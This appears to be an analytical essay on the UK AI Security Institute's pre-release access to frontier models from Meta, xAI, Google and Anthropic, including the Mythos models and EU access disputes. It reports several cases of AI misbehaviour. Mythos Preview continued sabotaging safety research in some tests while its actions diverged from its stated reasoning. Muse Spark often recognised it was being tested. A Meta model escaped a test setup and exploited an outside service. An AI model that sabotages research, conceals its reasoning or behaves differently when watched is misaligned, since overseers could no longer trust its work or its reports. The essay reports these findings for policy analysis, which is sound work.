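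In February 2026 OpenAI also gave about £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping advanced AI under human control. With additional support from Microsoft, this brought the fund to more than £27 million, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), so OpenAI provided about a fifth of it. The fund was already supporting 60 projects in eight countries, and the research may well be useful to OpenAI. But it is uncomfortable for an institute to take a large donation from a company whose models it tests, even if it spends the money on other people's research.

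Commercial goodwill explains the offices, donations and offers of free engineering help better than it explains the access. Ministers can announce an investment or open a data center, but few of them would notice whether AISI had the monitor's written reasoning or only its verdicts. A company that wanted to please them could have done so without giving skilled attackers that much help.

### Whether a law would cost Britain its access

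Reynolds said that Britain might pass a law and lose "access to the frontier models" as a result. Reynolds seems to have meant mainly that British customers might have to wait for new models or go without them, though the phrase could also mean that AISI might no longer see models early. Constantin also cites a Guardian report that officials feared a new regulator could lead to AISI losing its early access to American tools. Neither account quotes a lab threatening to withdraw anything.

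There is some evidence of delays for customers. Research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cited by Smith, found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulation, but Britain had no law on frontier AI, so its 7% must have another cause, such as data protection rules or a company's decision to launch at home first. Even if the EU's AI law caused the whole difference between Britain and the EU, it would account for four releases in a hundred.

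Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. OpenAI would lose much more money by leaving one of its three largest markets to avoid a few weeks of testing than by refusing a request from AISI today. A law that made testing a condition of sale would give Britain more bargaining power, though a company might respond by launching in Britain last. If the American government barred a lab from sharing a model, as it did for a time in 2026, a British law could keep the model off the British market but couldn't give AISI access to it.

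The better argument for the voluntary approach is that it may give AISI better access than a law would. Legislators would struggle to write the weekly meetings and custom prototypes of 2025 into a statute, and a company's lawyers would probably interpret any legal requirement as narrowly as they could. Engineers might also be slower to mention a weakness if they knew that AISI's findings could lead to a fine.

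But this is mainly an argument against giving AISI enforcement powers. Parliament could give a separate regulator the power to require a minimum period of testing, and let AISI and the labs agree on any deeper testing voluntarily. The officials quoted by The Guardian evidently think that even a separate regulator would damage AISI's relationship with the companies. They know the companies better than most of their critics do, but they also run a system that depends on the companies' willing cooperation, which gives them a strong reason to be cautious.

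## Meta, xAI and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro: less access, or later access

Companies choose whether to take part. The list of cooperating companies that Kanishka Narayan gave MPs in July 2026 did not include Meta, which owns Facebook and makes the Llama and Muse models, or xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which makes the chatbot Grok. Both had taken part in the testing session at Bletchley Park in 2023. Google was on the list, but AISI got access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after Google had released it to the public.

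Britain had the same experts, secrets and powers whichever company it was dealing with, so if some companies gave it less access, the reasons must lie mostly with those companies or their own government.

### The Seoul commitments

At Bletchley, the companies had only "recognised the importance" of working with governments on testing. In May 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea co-hosted. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed these Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to TIME, they pledged to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risks, and to explain whether and how outsiders such as government institutes had helped with the testing.

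The signatories also agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", including those by their "home governments", which for Meta and xAI meant the United States. No signatory promised to let Britain test its models, so a company could keep the commitment by disclosing that no government had tested its model.

### Meta's reasons for turning Britain down

Meta had doubts about British testing early on. In February 2024 it joined Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in asking AISI how long the tests would take and what would happen if they revealed a risk, according to The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. In April, people close to the matter told Politico that Meta hadn't given AISI access to the models it was about to release.

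Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs and once Britain's deputy prime minister, told Politico that companies couldn't keep "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction". He said Meta's "principal relationship" was with the American institute. According to the Center for AI Safety, a Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should have to comply only with American regulations.

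Clegg had a point, but the British and American institutes had just agreed to test models jointly, partly to avoid this problem. The spokesperson's argument was weaker because Britain was asking for a favor and had no regulation for Meta to comply with.

Meta may have shared a later Llama model with AISI before release, but there is no public evidence that it did. Some of the outside testing of Llama 2 took place after Meta made the model available to download in July 2023. In its submission for the Bletchley summit, Meta (2023) reported that more than 2,500 hackers had tested Llama 2 and other companies' models at a security conference that August. Meta released Llama 3.1 a year after Llama 2 and called it the "first frontier-level open source AI model". The Center for AI Policy's *Meta conducts limited safety testing of Llama 3.1* criticized that release, partly because Meta disclosed little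 about the model's training data.

### How publishing the weights changes the test

The Llama models were open-weight, so anyone could download them. Testing their safeguards was much less useful as a result, because anyone with the weights could run the model without Meta's filters and retrain it until it stopped refusing. OpenAI could patch the jailbreaks AISI found because its models ran on its own servers. Meta could improve the next version of Llama, but not the copies people already had. The main question about an open-weight model is therefore what it can do without its safeguards.

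Outsiders can study Meta's open Llama models without asking permission. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice-president, told British parliamentarians in February 2026 that he thought of open models as "a glass box instead of a black box", according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He is right that UK AISI could do more with Llama than with most closed models, including retraining and inspection, the work it had wanted model weights for in 2023. AISI tested several publicly available models in April 2024, and that November it examined Llama 3.1 with the American and Singaporean institutes.

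After release, though, nobody can act fully on a bad result. If AISI found that a published model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, Meta could warn people and be more careful next time, whereas before release it could have retrained the model or kept the weights private. Even Matt Clifford, who argued in 2023 for doing without weights, made an exception for models like Llama.

The other labs' objections to handing over weights hardly applied to Meta either. It was about to publish the weights, so giving Britain a copy would have put its secrets at risk for only a few weeks. Publishing the weights also made early access more valuable to the public, though it may have made a British test seem unnecessary to Meta.

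Meta's strongest models soon stopped being open. In April 2026, two months after Sherman described the glass box, Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* assessed the danger from users "without access to model weights". It concluded that before safeguards the model probably reached Meta's "high risk" category for chemical and biological weapons, which made it the kind of model AISI exists largely to test.

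Meta did bring in private testers. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark showed signs of recognizing tests more often than any model it had examined before. An outside red team found a handful of jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them before launch. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests of the model's hacking ability. In July Meta opened an updated version to outside developers. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) had concluded that Meta could no longer rule out a high hacking risk before safeguards were applied. By October Meta also had a newer family of models, which *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) described as helping AI agents with complex work. It is unknown whether AISI tested any of these models before release.

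So Meta wanted outside expertise, but it may have preferred private testers because they were easier to control. According to eWeek, Meta disclosed in August 2026 that a mistake in the test setup of Irregular, a private tester, had let one of Meta's models onto the internet, where it exploited a weakness in another organization's service. AISI also had tests get out of control that summer, so the accident is weak evidence for choosing either private or government testers.

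If Meta simply preferred to deal with its own government, it should have been one of the first companies to sign with CAISI. By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with five other labs, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, but not with Meta. *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (Moon, 2026) and *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) both report that in June the US government was urging Meta to submit its models too. Meta may have shared models with CAISI informally, and it may have signed since June. But Clegg had described the American institute as Meta's principal relationship two years earlier, so his argument looks more like a reason for turning Britain down than a description of Meta's dealings with the US government.

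### What xAI shared, and with whom

xAI's record with AISI is harder to establish. In its safety framework, xAI (2025) credited experts at four American organizations, including CAISI's parent agency, NIST, with helping to identify the steps in making a biological or chemical weapon that its models shouldn't assist with. It didn't list AISI among them. It also cited independent tests of its models' hacking ability without naming the testers, so AISI could have been one. The company wrote that it might give "appropriate government agencies" unredacted versions of its safety publications, which is a promise about documents rather than models.

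In early 2026 an MP asked whether AISI had tested the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Narayan refused to say, citing commercial and security reasons, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He gave similar answers to two questions about Grok, in February (Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026)) and in March (Parallel Parliament). These refusals are not evidence either way about xAI or Meta, because the first one also covered OpenAI and Anthropic, which were cooperating with AISI.

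Narayan's other statements are more informative but don't quite agree. On 20 May he told MPs that AISI had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models, according to Parallel Parliament. Seven weeks later he named only Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). A written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* had given the same three as examples of companies whose models AISI had tested.

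The July statement is probably better evidence. An MP had just told Narayan that Britain was relying on the good graces of the Americans, so he had good reason to add xAI and Meta if he could. "Engaged with" could also mean only a few meetings. But he may have had to keep some arrangements confidential, so AISI's access to Grok remains unknown.

Press reports from May 2026 leave it unclear whether Google and xAI agreed to testing by Britain's AISI. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that Microsoft, Google and xAI had all agreed to testing by both CAISI and AISI. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* mentioned a British agreement only for Microsoft. ITPro seems to have mistakenly attributed Microsoft's British agreement to the other two companies as well.

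xAI's agreement with CAISI is certain, but its reasons aren't, because it didn't respond when Reuters asked for comment. It signed at the same time as Google and Microsoft, while Washington was alarmed by the hacking ability of Anthropic's new Mythos model. xAI also had business to protect. In July 2025 it had won a $200 million contract from the Pentagon and announced that other federal agencies would be able to buy "Grok for Government", as the CyberScoop reporter Johnson described. A company that sells AI to the military would find it awkward to refuse a security test that its competitors had accepted. Britain had much less to offer or withhold.

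Staff shortages could have pushed xAI the same way. The company was founded in 2023, and its framework suggests that its safety operation was modest. xAI relied mostly on public tests, and its standard for releasing a model was that the model lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. A small team would have struggled to supply the custom versions and weekly meetings that OpenAI gave AISI in 2025. If xAI had time to work with only one government, it would naturally have chosen the one that bought its products. But a company with few testers also had the most to gain from free testing by a skilled government team.

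Musk's stated beliefs are a poor guide to what xAI did. At Bletchley he called for an independent referee who could watch the leading AI companies and sound the alarm. But xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and still hadn't published a safety report by the end of August, according to TIME. The company argued in its framework that putting Grok on Musk's social network, X, opened the model's behavior to public scrutiny. Like Meta's glass box, this lets outsiders examine a model closely only after release. Musk has also quarreled publicly with Labour ministers since the British riots of August 2024. That can't have made him eager to help them, but there is no evidence that it affected AISI's access.

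### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google was the first company to give AISI a model early, with Gemini Ultra. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and later told TIME that AISI got that model only after the release. The exact date AISI got access is unknown.

Google called the release "experimental". Within days it gave the model to all its free users, writing on X that it wanted to get its most intelligent model to more people "asap". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that Google had published no safety report because the release was experimental. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the results when it launched the production version.

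Google published a short model card, its name for a system card, 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with the test results, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. Google mentioned outside testers without naming them. A longer report appeared in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025).

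On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They objected to the late and thin model card and to Google's failure to confirm whether AISI had tested the model. One signatory, Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public for feedback when the brakes fail. The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish its safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the government agencies and private testers involved in each release, with the dates of their tests.

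Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models, with Gemini 2.5 no exception, went through rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI". This was accurate but easy to misread, because Google didn't mention that AISI's check came after the release. Google also told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had tested the model.

The two sides disagreed about what counts as a release. If March was only a trial, then Google could test the model, listen to its users and publish a report at the real launch, and AISI may well have had access before then. The parliamentarians' definition makes more sense for a security test, because a criminal can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one, and Google had given this one to hundreds of millions of people. Later claims about "pre-deployment" access mean little unless everyone agrees when deployment begins.

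It is less clear that Google broke the Seoul commitments, because they set no deadline for publishing. At the White House in July 2023, Google had made a more specific promise to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than existing models. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) judged that this promise almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither the Seoul nor the White House commitments required Google to give AISI the model before releasing it, and only the loosely worded 2023 promise to Sunak came close to requiring that.

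Like Google, other companies published late or disclosed little. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and Nolan found Meta's model card for Llama 4 about as brief as Google's. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, said his group had concentrated on Google because it was nearby. DeepMind's London base had also made it easier for the company to work with AISI.

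Google seems to have returned to early access afterward. The MP who questioned Narayan in January 2026 noted that Google had given AISI Gemini 3 before release, and by July Narayan was including Google's recent core models among those AISI had tested early. Google had also signed its two agreements with Britain in December 2025. The parliamentarians' letter may have helped, but Google could already have been negotiating those agreements. Google seems to have rushed the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro, as Anthropic had with Claude 3 a year earlier, rather than decided to stop working with AISI.

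### Comparing the records

The table covers AISI's access. A company marked as unknown may have refused to share a model, shared it in secret or never received a request.

| Release | Company | Model | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Google | Gemini Ultra | Before release |
| Spring 2024 | Meta | Next Llama models | None shortly before release, according to Politico's sources |
| July 2024 | Meta | Llama 3.1 | Unknown before release; tested afterward |
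| March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | After release; exact date unknown |
| April 2025 | Meta | Llama 4 | Unknown |
| July 2025 | xAI | Grok 4 | Unknown |
| November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 | Before release |
| April 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark | Unknown |
| July 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | Unknown |
| By October 2026 | Meta | Muse Wonder | Unknown |

The direct cost of testing can't explain much of this. Meta and Google are among the richest companies in the world, and both already worked with private testers. Delaying a release costs more, which probably explains why Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before AISI had seen it. Meta has a weaker excuse, because it gave early versions of Muse Spark to a small share of its users before the full launch and let a few outside customers try version 1.1 in advance. AISI could have tested both versions in those weeks without holding up either release.

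A difference in beliefs fits Meta's case better. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 declaration on extinction risk, but Meta's leaders did not. Sherman told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that such risks were extreme but "also remote", and that companies should also think about more immediate harms. Beliefs fit xAI and Google less well, because xAI's founder had warned about AI for years, and Google had the same leaders when AISI got Gemini Ultra early as when it got Gemini 2.5 Pro late. A company whose leaders worry about AI may be more willing to share its models, but it won't necessarily do so.

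Meta's record is also evidence against the idea that companies share models mainly to win over the British government. Facebook and Instagram fall under Britain's Online Safety Act, so Meta had more to fear from British regulators than Anthropic did. Meta also knew what AISI could offer. Sherman called it "a global thought leader" and said governments have intelligence that companies sometimes lack. But there is no public sign that Meta gave AISI an unreleased model.

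Companies that withheld models faced no legal penalty. On the afternoon Sherman gave evidence, Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that British regulators mostly wait until an AI system is released to check whether it complies with the law. The lack of penalties applied to every company, so it can't explain why some gave more access than others, but it does explain why a company could keep refusing.

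The government's secrecy made refusing even easier, because the public couldn't tell which companies had cooperated. Politico's report put pressure on the companies in 2024, and the government could do the same by publishing a yearly list of those that had given AISI early access, without naming the models. The list would reveal few commercial secrets, since Narayan has already publicly named three of the companies.

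## The first Mythos model: access for Britain but not for most other governments

The records of Meta, xAI and Google cover dealings with the same government. In April 2026, many governments wanted to examine an Anthropic model, but the company let very few of them do so.

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April as Claude Mythos Preview. Most reports shortened this to "Mythos", which became confusing after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and then Mythos 5.1. The difference matters for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which received its first offer of access when Mythos Preview was the only version but eventually tested Mythos 5.

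### Why Anthropic restricted the model

Anthropic's staff began using an early version widely on 24 February. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

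This ability is as useful to criminals as to the people who repair software, so Anthropic decided not to sell the model to everyone. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix the worst flaws in their software before models with similar abilities became common. Anthropic called the program Project Glasswing and offered up to $100 million in free use. Its safety policy didn't require it to restrict the model or set up the program.

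Anthropic monitored the partners for misuse but didn't block suspicious requests, so that its filters wouldn't interfere with the defenders' work. The lack of blocking made the model more useful to a foreign cyber agency, but also more dangerous if someone stole the agency's login.

Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos's hacking abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of hacking benchmarks. Anthropic's announcement also advertised its product, which was a good reason to want an outside test.

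### When AISI got the model

UK AISI had Mythos Preview before the announcement, though the exact date it received access is unknown. It wrote that it had tested "pre-release snapshots" of the model, which are copies saved at different points in training. *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026), a Financial Times article, also reports that AISI evaluated the model before its rollout.

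The system card doesn't name AISI. It thanks outside testers, "including government organizations", and describes some of their results anonymously. Two sets of results closely match tests AISI has described publicly. The passages reporting them also use the British spellings "defences" and "behaviour", while the rest of the document uses American spellings. AISI almost certainly supplied these passages, so it had probably finished much of its work by 7 April.

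AISI may not have been the first outsider to get access to the model, because many of the commercial partners had already been using it for several weeks by the day of the announcement. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, so AISI's findings could not have delayed a public launch. Anthropic considered the outside results in its overall risk assessment, but said it decided to restrict the model because of its own tests.

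### What AISI found

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its hacking tests on 13 April, six days after the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model had completed any of these challenges before April 2025.

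Those challenges test one skill at a time, while a real attack combines many. To test the combination, AISI had built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and that AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across its attempts, and the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that point, so an attacker able to pay for more tokens could probably have done better.

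But the simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones, because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary computers there, so AISI learned little about how it would handle the industrial ones.

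CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* describes this evaluation as a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure, which goes well beyond what AISI found in April. The description would have been somewhat more accurate a month later, when AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. That version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

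AISI also examined whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if a company used it as a research assistant. The matching results in the system card show no sabotage when the model started from scratch. The testers then gave it records of work in which an AI had already begun sabotage. An early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. In about two thirds of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, what it did or reported didn't match its written reasoning.

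Anthropic wrote that it was disappointed by this result, though it considered the weakness fairly narrow. The partner companies were unlikely to find it, because they were using the model to look for bugs in their own software. A company would want this kind of information from a specialist tester, and Anthropic got it early enough to compare two versions of the model.

The British government benefited too. On 15 April, two ministers warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that used to require rare skills. Other governments had to rely on Anthropic's announcement and whatever AISI chose to publish.

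### Whether AISI was the only foreign body with access

In May 2026 The New York Times reported that AISI was the only government organization outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. CEPA made the broader claim that AISI was the only non-American given access to judge the model's safety. Dubois and Murgia wrote more carefully on 1 June that the British government was the only "known" entity outside the United States with access.

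No foreign government other than Britain's is publicly known to have tested Mythos Preview by that date, and several governments said they hadn't. But Anthropic didn't name most of the organizations in Project Glasswing or the government bodies among its testers, and some of these may have been foreign.

For companies, the claim was soon out of date, if it had ever been true. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organizations would join the project. ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that they were in 15 countries.

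Britain had access to Mythos before parts of the American government did. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 16 April that the White House and Anthropic were still discussing how federal agencies might use the model. At the same time, the administration was trying to blacklist Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after its feud with the Pentagon.

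### What the European Union asked for and received

Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice and was in contact with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The EU still didn't get early access to Mythos Preview. Haeck and Clark (2026) reported in Politico on 13 April that regulators in Europe were not being kept informed, in an article titled *European regulators sidelined on Anthropic superhacking model*. The AI Office didn't answer when Politico asked whether it had access, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

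Commission officials met Anthropic two days later, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. They wanted to know what the model could do, what it meant for European cybersecurity and what Anthropic planned for Project Glasswing. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that by May the two sides had met four or five times, but the EU still had no access. At the end of that month, officials flew to San Francisco to negotiate joining Project Glasswing.

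The Commission was therefore asking to use a model that Anthropic had already announced. If the AI Office asked to test it before the announcement, as AISI did, neither side has said so publicly.

Over the last weekend in May, Anthropic agreed to offer ENISA access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA helps protect Europe's networks but doesn't enforce the EU's AI Act, so the offer did little for the AI Office. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides still had to agree how ENISA would keep the model secure and how much Anthropic would see of the EU's systems while ENISA used the model on them.

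They hadn't finished when the US issued its export order on 12 June (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). ENISA lost the access it had been promised, although some early users, including the security companies Dragos and Cisco, kept Mythos Preview (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). On 1 July, as the order ended, the Commission confirmed that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026).

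ENISA got access to Mythos 5 and was testing it by 10 September, five months after AISI published its first results, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that ENISA still didn't have the newer Mythos 5.1. The AI Office has no publicly known access to any Mythos model.

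### How Anthropic explained the difference

Anthropic hardly explained why Britain got access and most other governments did not. It declined to comment to the Financial Times on its offer to ENISA. In May it also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

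Anthropic's general explanation was that the model was dangerous and that each new organization in Project Glasswing had to meet its security requirements. This could justify a slow start with ENISA, but Anthropic didn't say publicly that any European agency had failed to meet those requirements. In April its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was "excited" for all of America's allies to use the technology to defend democracies. France and Germany are also allies, so his statement doesn't explain why Britain got access first.

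A likelier explanation appears in Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*, in which an unnamed person familiar with the talks said that EU access would probably need the US government's approval. This was in late May, before the export order. A few days later, Anthropic wrote that it had worked closely with the US government before expanding Project Glasswing. If Anthropic needed informal permission to give ENISA the model, it may have been reluctant to ask while officials in Washington were trying to blacklist the company.

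### Whether European law could have forced Anthropic to give access

The EU's AI Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market, and Anthropic hadn't put Mythos Preview on sale anywhere. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the law, told Politico that this was why the EU had been sidelined. The law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* leaves open whether the law applied, but says Anthropic could probably rely on an exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market.

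Farrell (2026), who works on EU policy at the think tank Pour Demain, argued in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that the EU had more room to act. He pointed out that the law covers a model from the start of its training if the company plans to sell it in Europe. But Anthropic said it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, so even on his reading the EU would have had to show that the law covered this version.

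The AI Office also couldn't enforce the law until 2 August. In May a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the office would make sure it received Mythos after that date if it needed to. Anthropic made its offer to ENISA a few weeks later. The approaching date may have contributed to the offer, especially as Anthropic was by then preparing to sell models of similar ability to all its customers, including Europeans. But the offer came in the same week as the expansion to 150 other organizations, so it may simply have been part of that expansion.

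### How other governments fared

Politico asked eight national cyber agencies in Europe, and only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model. Its head, Claudia Plattner, said the talks had given the agency meaningful insight into how the model worked, but the BSI hadn't been able to test it.

Canada and Australia, like Britain, belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, and both have set up AI institutes, Australia only this year. But neither had any publicly known access by June. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told reporters that many other countries wanted to learn from AISI after its Mythos test, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She named France, Germany and Canada as countries Britain would work with.

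| Government body | Before the announcement on 7 April | By early June | By 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AISI | Tested early versions of Mythos Preview | Had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview | Had tested Mythos 5 |
| EU's AI Office | No known access | No known access | No known access |
| EU's ENISA | No known access | Offer to join Project Glasswing | Testing Mythos 5 |
| Germany's BSI | No known access | Talks with Anthropic; no known test | Unknown |
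| Canada and Australia | No known access | No known access | Unknown |

These arrangements let governments do very different things. Anthropic's signing of the code of practice gave the AI Office regular contact with the company and a basis for later demands, but no access to a model. ENISA's place in Project Glasswing would have let it look for flaws in European systems. That is useful for defense but comes too late to influence how a company first releases a model. AISI could tell Anthropic about problems while the company was still training the model and deciding who should get it.

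### Which reasons fit

The contrast fits the expertise explanation fairly well. AISI had experienced testers and attack simulations ready to run. The AI Office had over 125 staff, but it struggled to hire specialists and offered them contracts of at most six years. Its post of lead scientific adviser, first advertised in late 2024, was still empty in April 2026. A company that wanted useful results within a few weeks would have chosen AISI.

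But expertise doesn't explain why Anthropic made European agencies wait to use the model for defense. ENISA didn't need AISI's simulations to look for flaws in European networks, and Anthropic had given the model to dozens of private companies for similar work. OpenAI also offered the Commission access to a new model in May, when the EU had the same staff and laws. OpenAI may have considered its model less dangerous or had less to fear from Washington. Either way, the delay was partly due to Anthropic or its relations with the American government.

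This case gives little support to the idea that AI companies give governments access because they want classified knowledge. AISI's published results come from tests on simulated networks and tests of sabotage, neither of which requires state secrets. British officials may have contributed secret knowledge to unpublished tests of Mythos Preview, including tests related to weapons. But if Anthropic wanted that kind of help, it also had reason to seek it from France, which has nuclear weapons, and there is no sign that France got the model.

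If Anthropic mainly wanted goodwill, it should have put the EU ahead of Britain, because the EU has a larger market and binding law. The best counterargument is that European law gave the EU little power over a model that wasn't on sale, so Anthropic could put off the EU until it had something to sell there. That would explain the timing of the June offer, but not why Britain, with even less legal power, got the model in the spring.

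Anthropic named several private testers in the system card, including METR and Epoch AI, but left out AISI, which would have impressed more readers. AISI may have asked to be left out. Six days later, though, AISI, a respected government institute, publicly confirmed that the model was a large step forward in hacking, while sceptics were accusing Anthropic of hype. This worrying result was good publicity for a company that had just called its own model too dangerous to sell. The EU couldn't have provided such confirmation as quickly or as credibly, so a company seeking publicity would also have chosen AISI.

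Britain's older relationship with Anthropic probably mattered a great deal. AISI had been testing the company's models since 2024, and the two had already agreed on the sort of terms that Anthropic and ENISA spent months negotiating. Sending AISI another model was much easier for Anthropic than starting with a new agency. But this doesn't explain why Anthropic began working with AISI.

AISI's skill and Britain's closeness to Washington are the hardest explanations to separate. Canada and Australia are nearly as close to Washington and had no known access, so closeness wasn't enough on its own. Their institutes are also newer, and comparing them with Britain's can't show whether skill would have been enough without closeness. That would require a country with testers as good as Britain's but weaker ties to the United States, and there doesn't seem to be one. It is also unknown whether Anthropic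 asked the American government before sending the model to AISI.

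## Mythos 5.1 and the White House request to withhold models from Britain

In April 2026, AISI finished testing Mythos Preview before the White House and Anthropic had agreed on how federal agencies might use it. By September, the White House wanted American agencies to test new models before British ones did, and it asked Anthropic and OpenAI to arrange this. Anthropic released a newer model, Mythos 5.1, without giving it to AISI. The White House reportedly dropped the request within weeks, but until then the companies had to choose between their own government and a foreign one they had worked with for years.

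### The American restrictions of June 2026

Until that spring, the Trump administration had favored fast AI development with few rules, hoping to beat China. It changed course in early May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It signed the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order promising a "voluntary process" for companies to share models with the government 30 days before a wide release. The order ruled out turning the process into a licensing system, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

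On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organizations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. The two are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company was releasing Mythos 5 "in collaboration with the US government". Three days later the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to shut off both models for everyone. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026) reports that a peer told the House of Lords that Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to act.

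The US government was worried about what Anthropic described as a "potential narrow, non-universal" jailbreak. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access to its models to end the controls. The government lifted the controls on 1 July, after 19 days.

AISI had already tested the two models when the controls came in. In the same Lords debate, on 16 June, a minister said AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos and Fable before their release.

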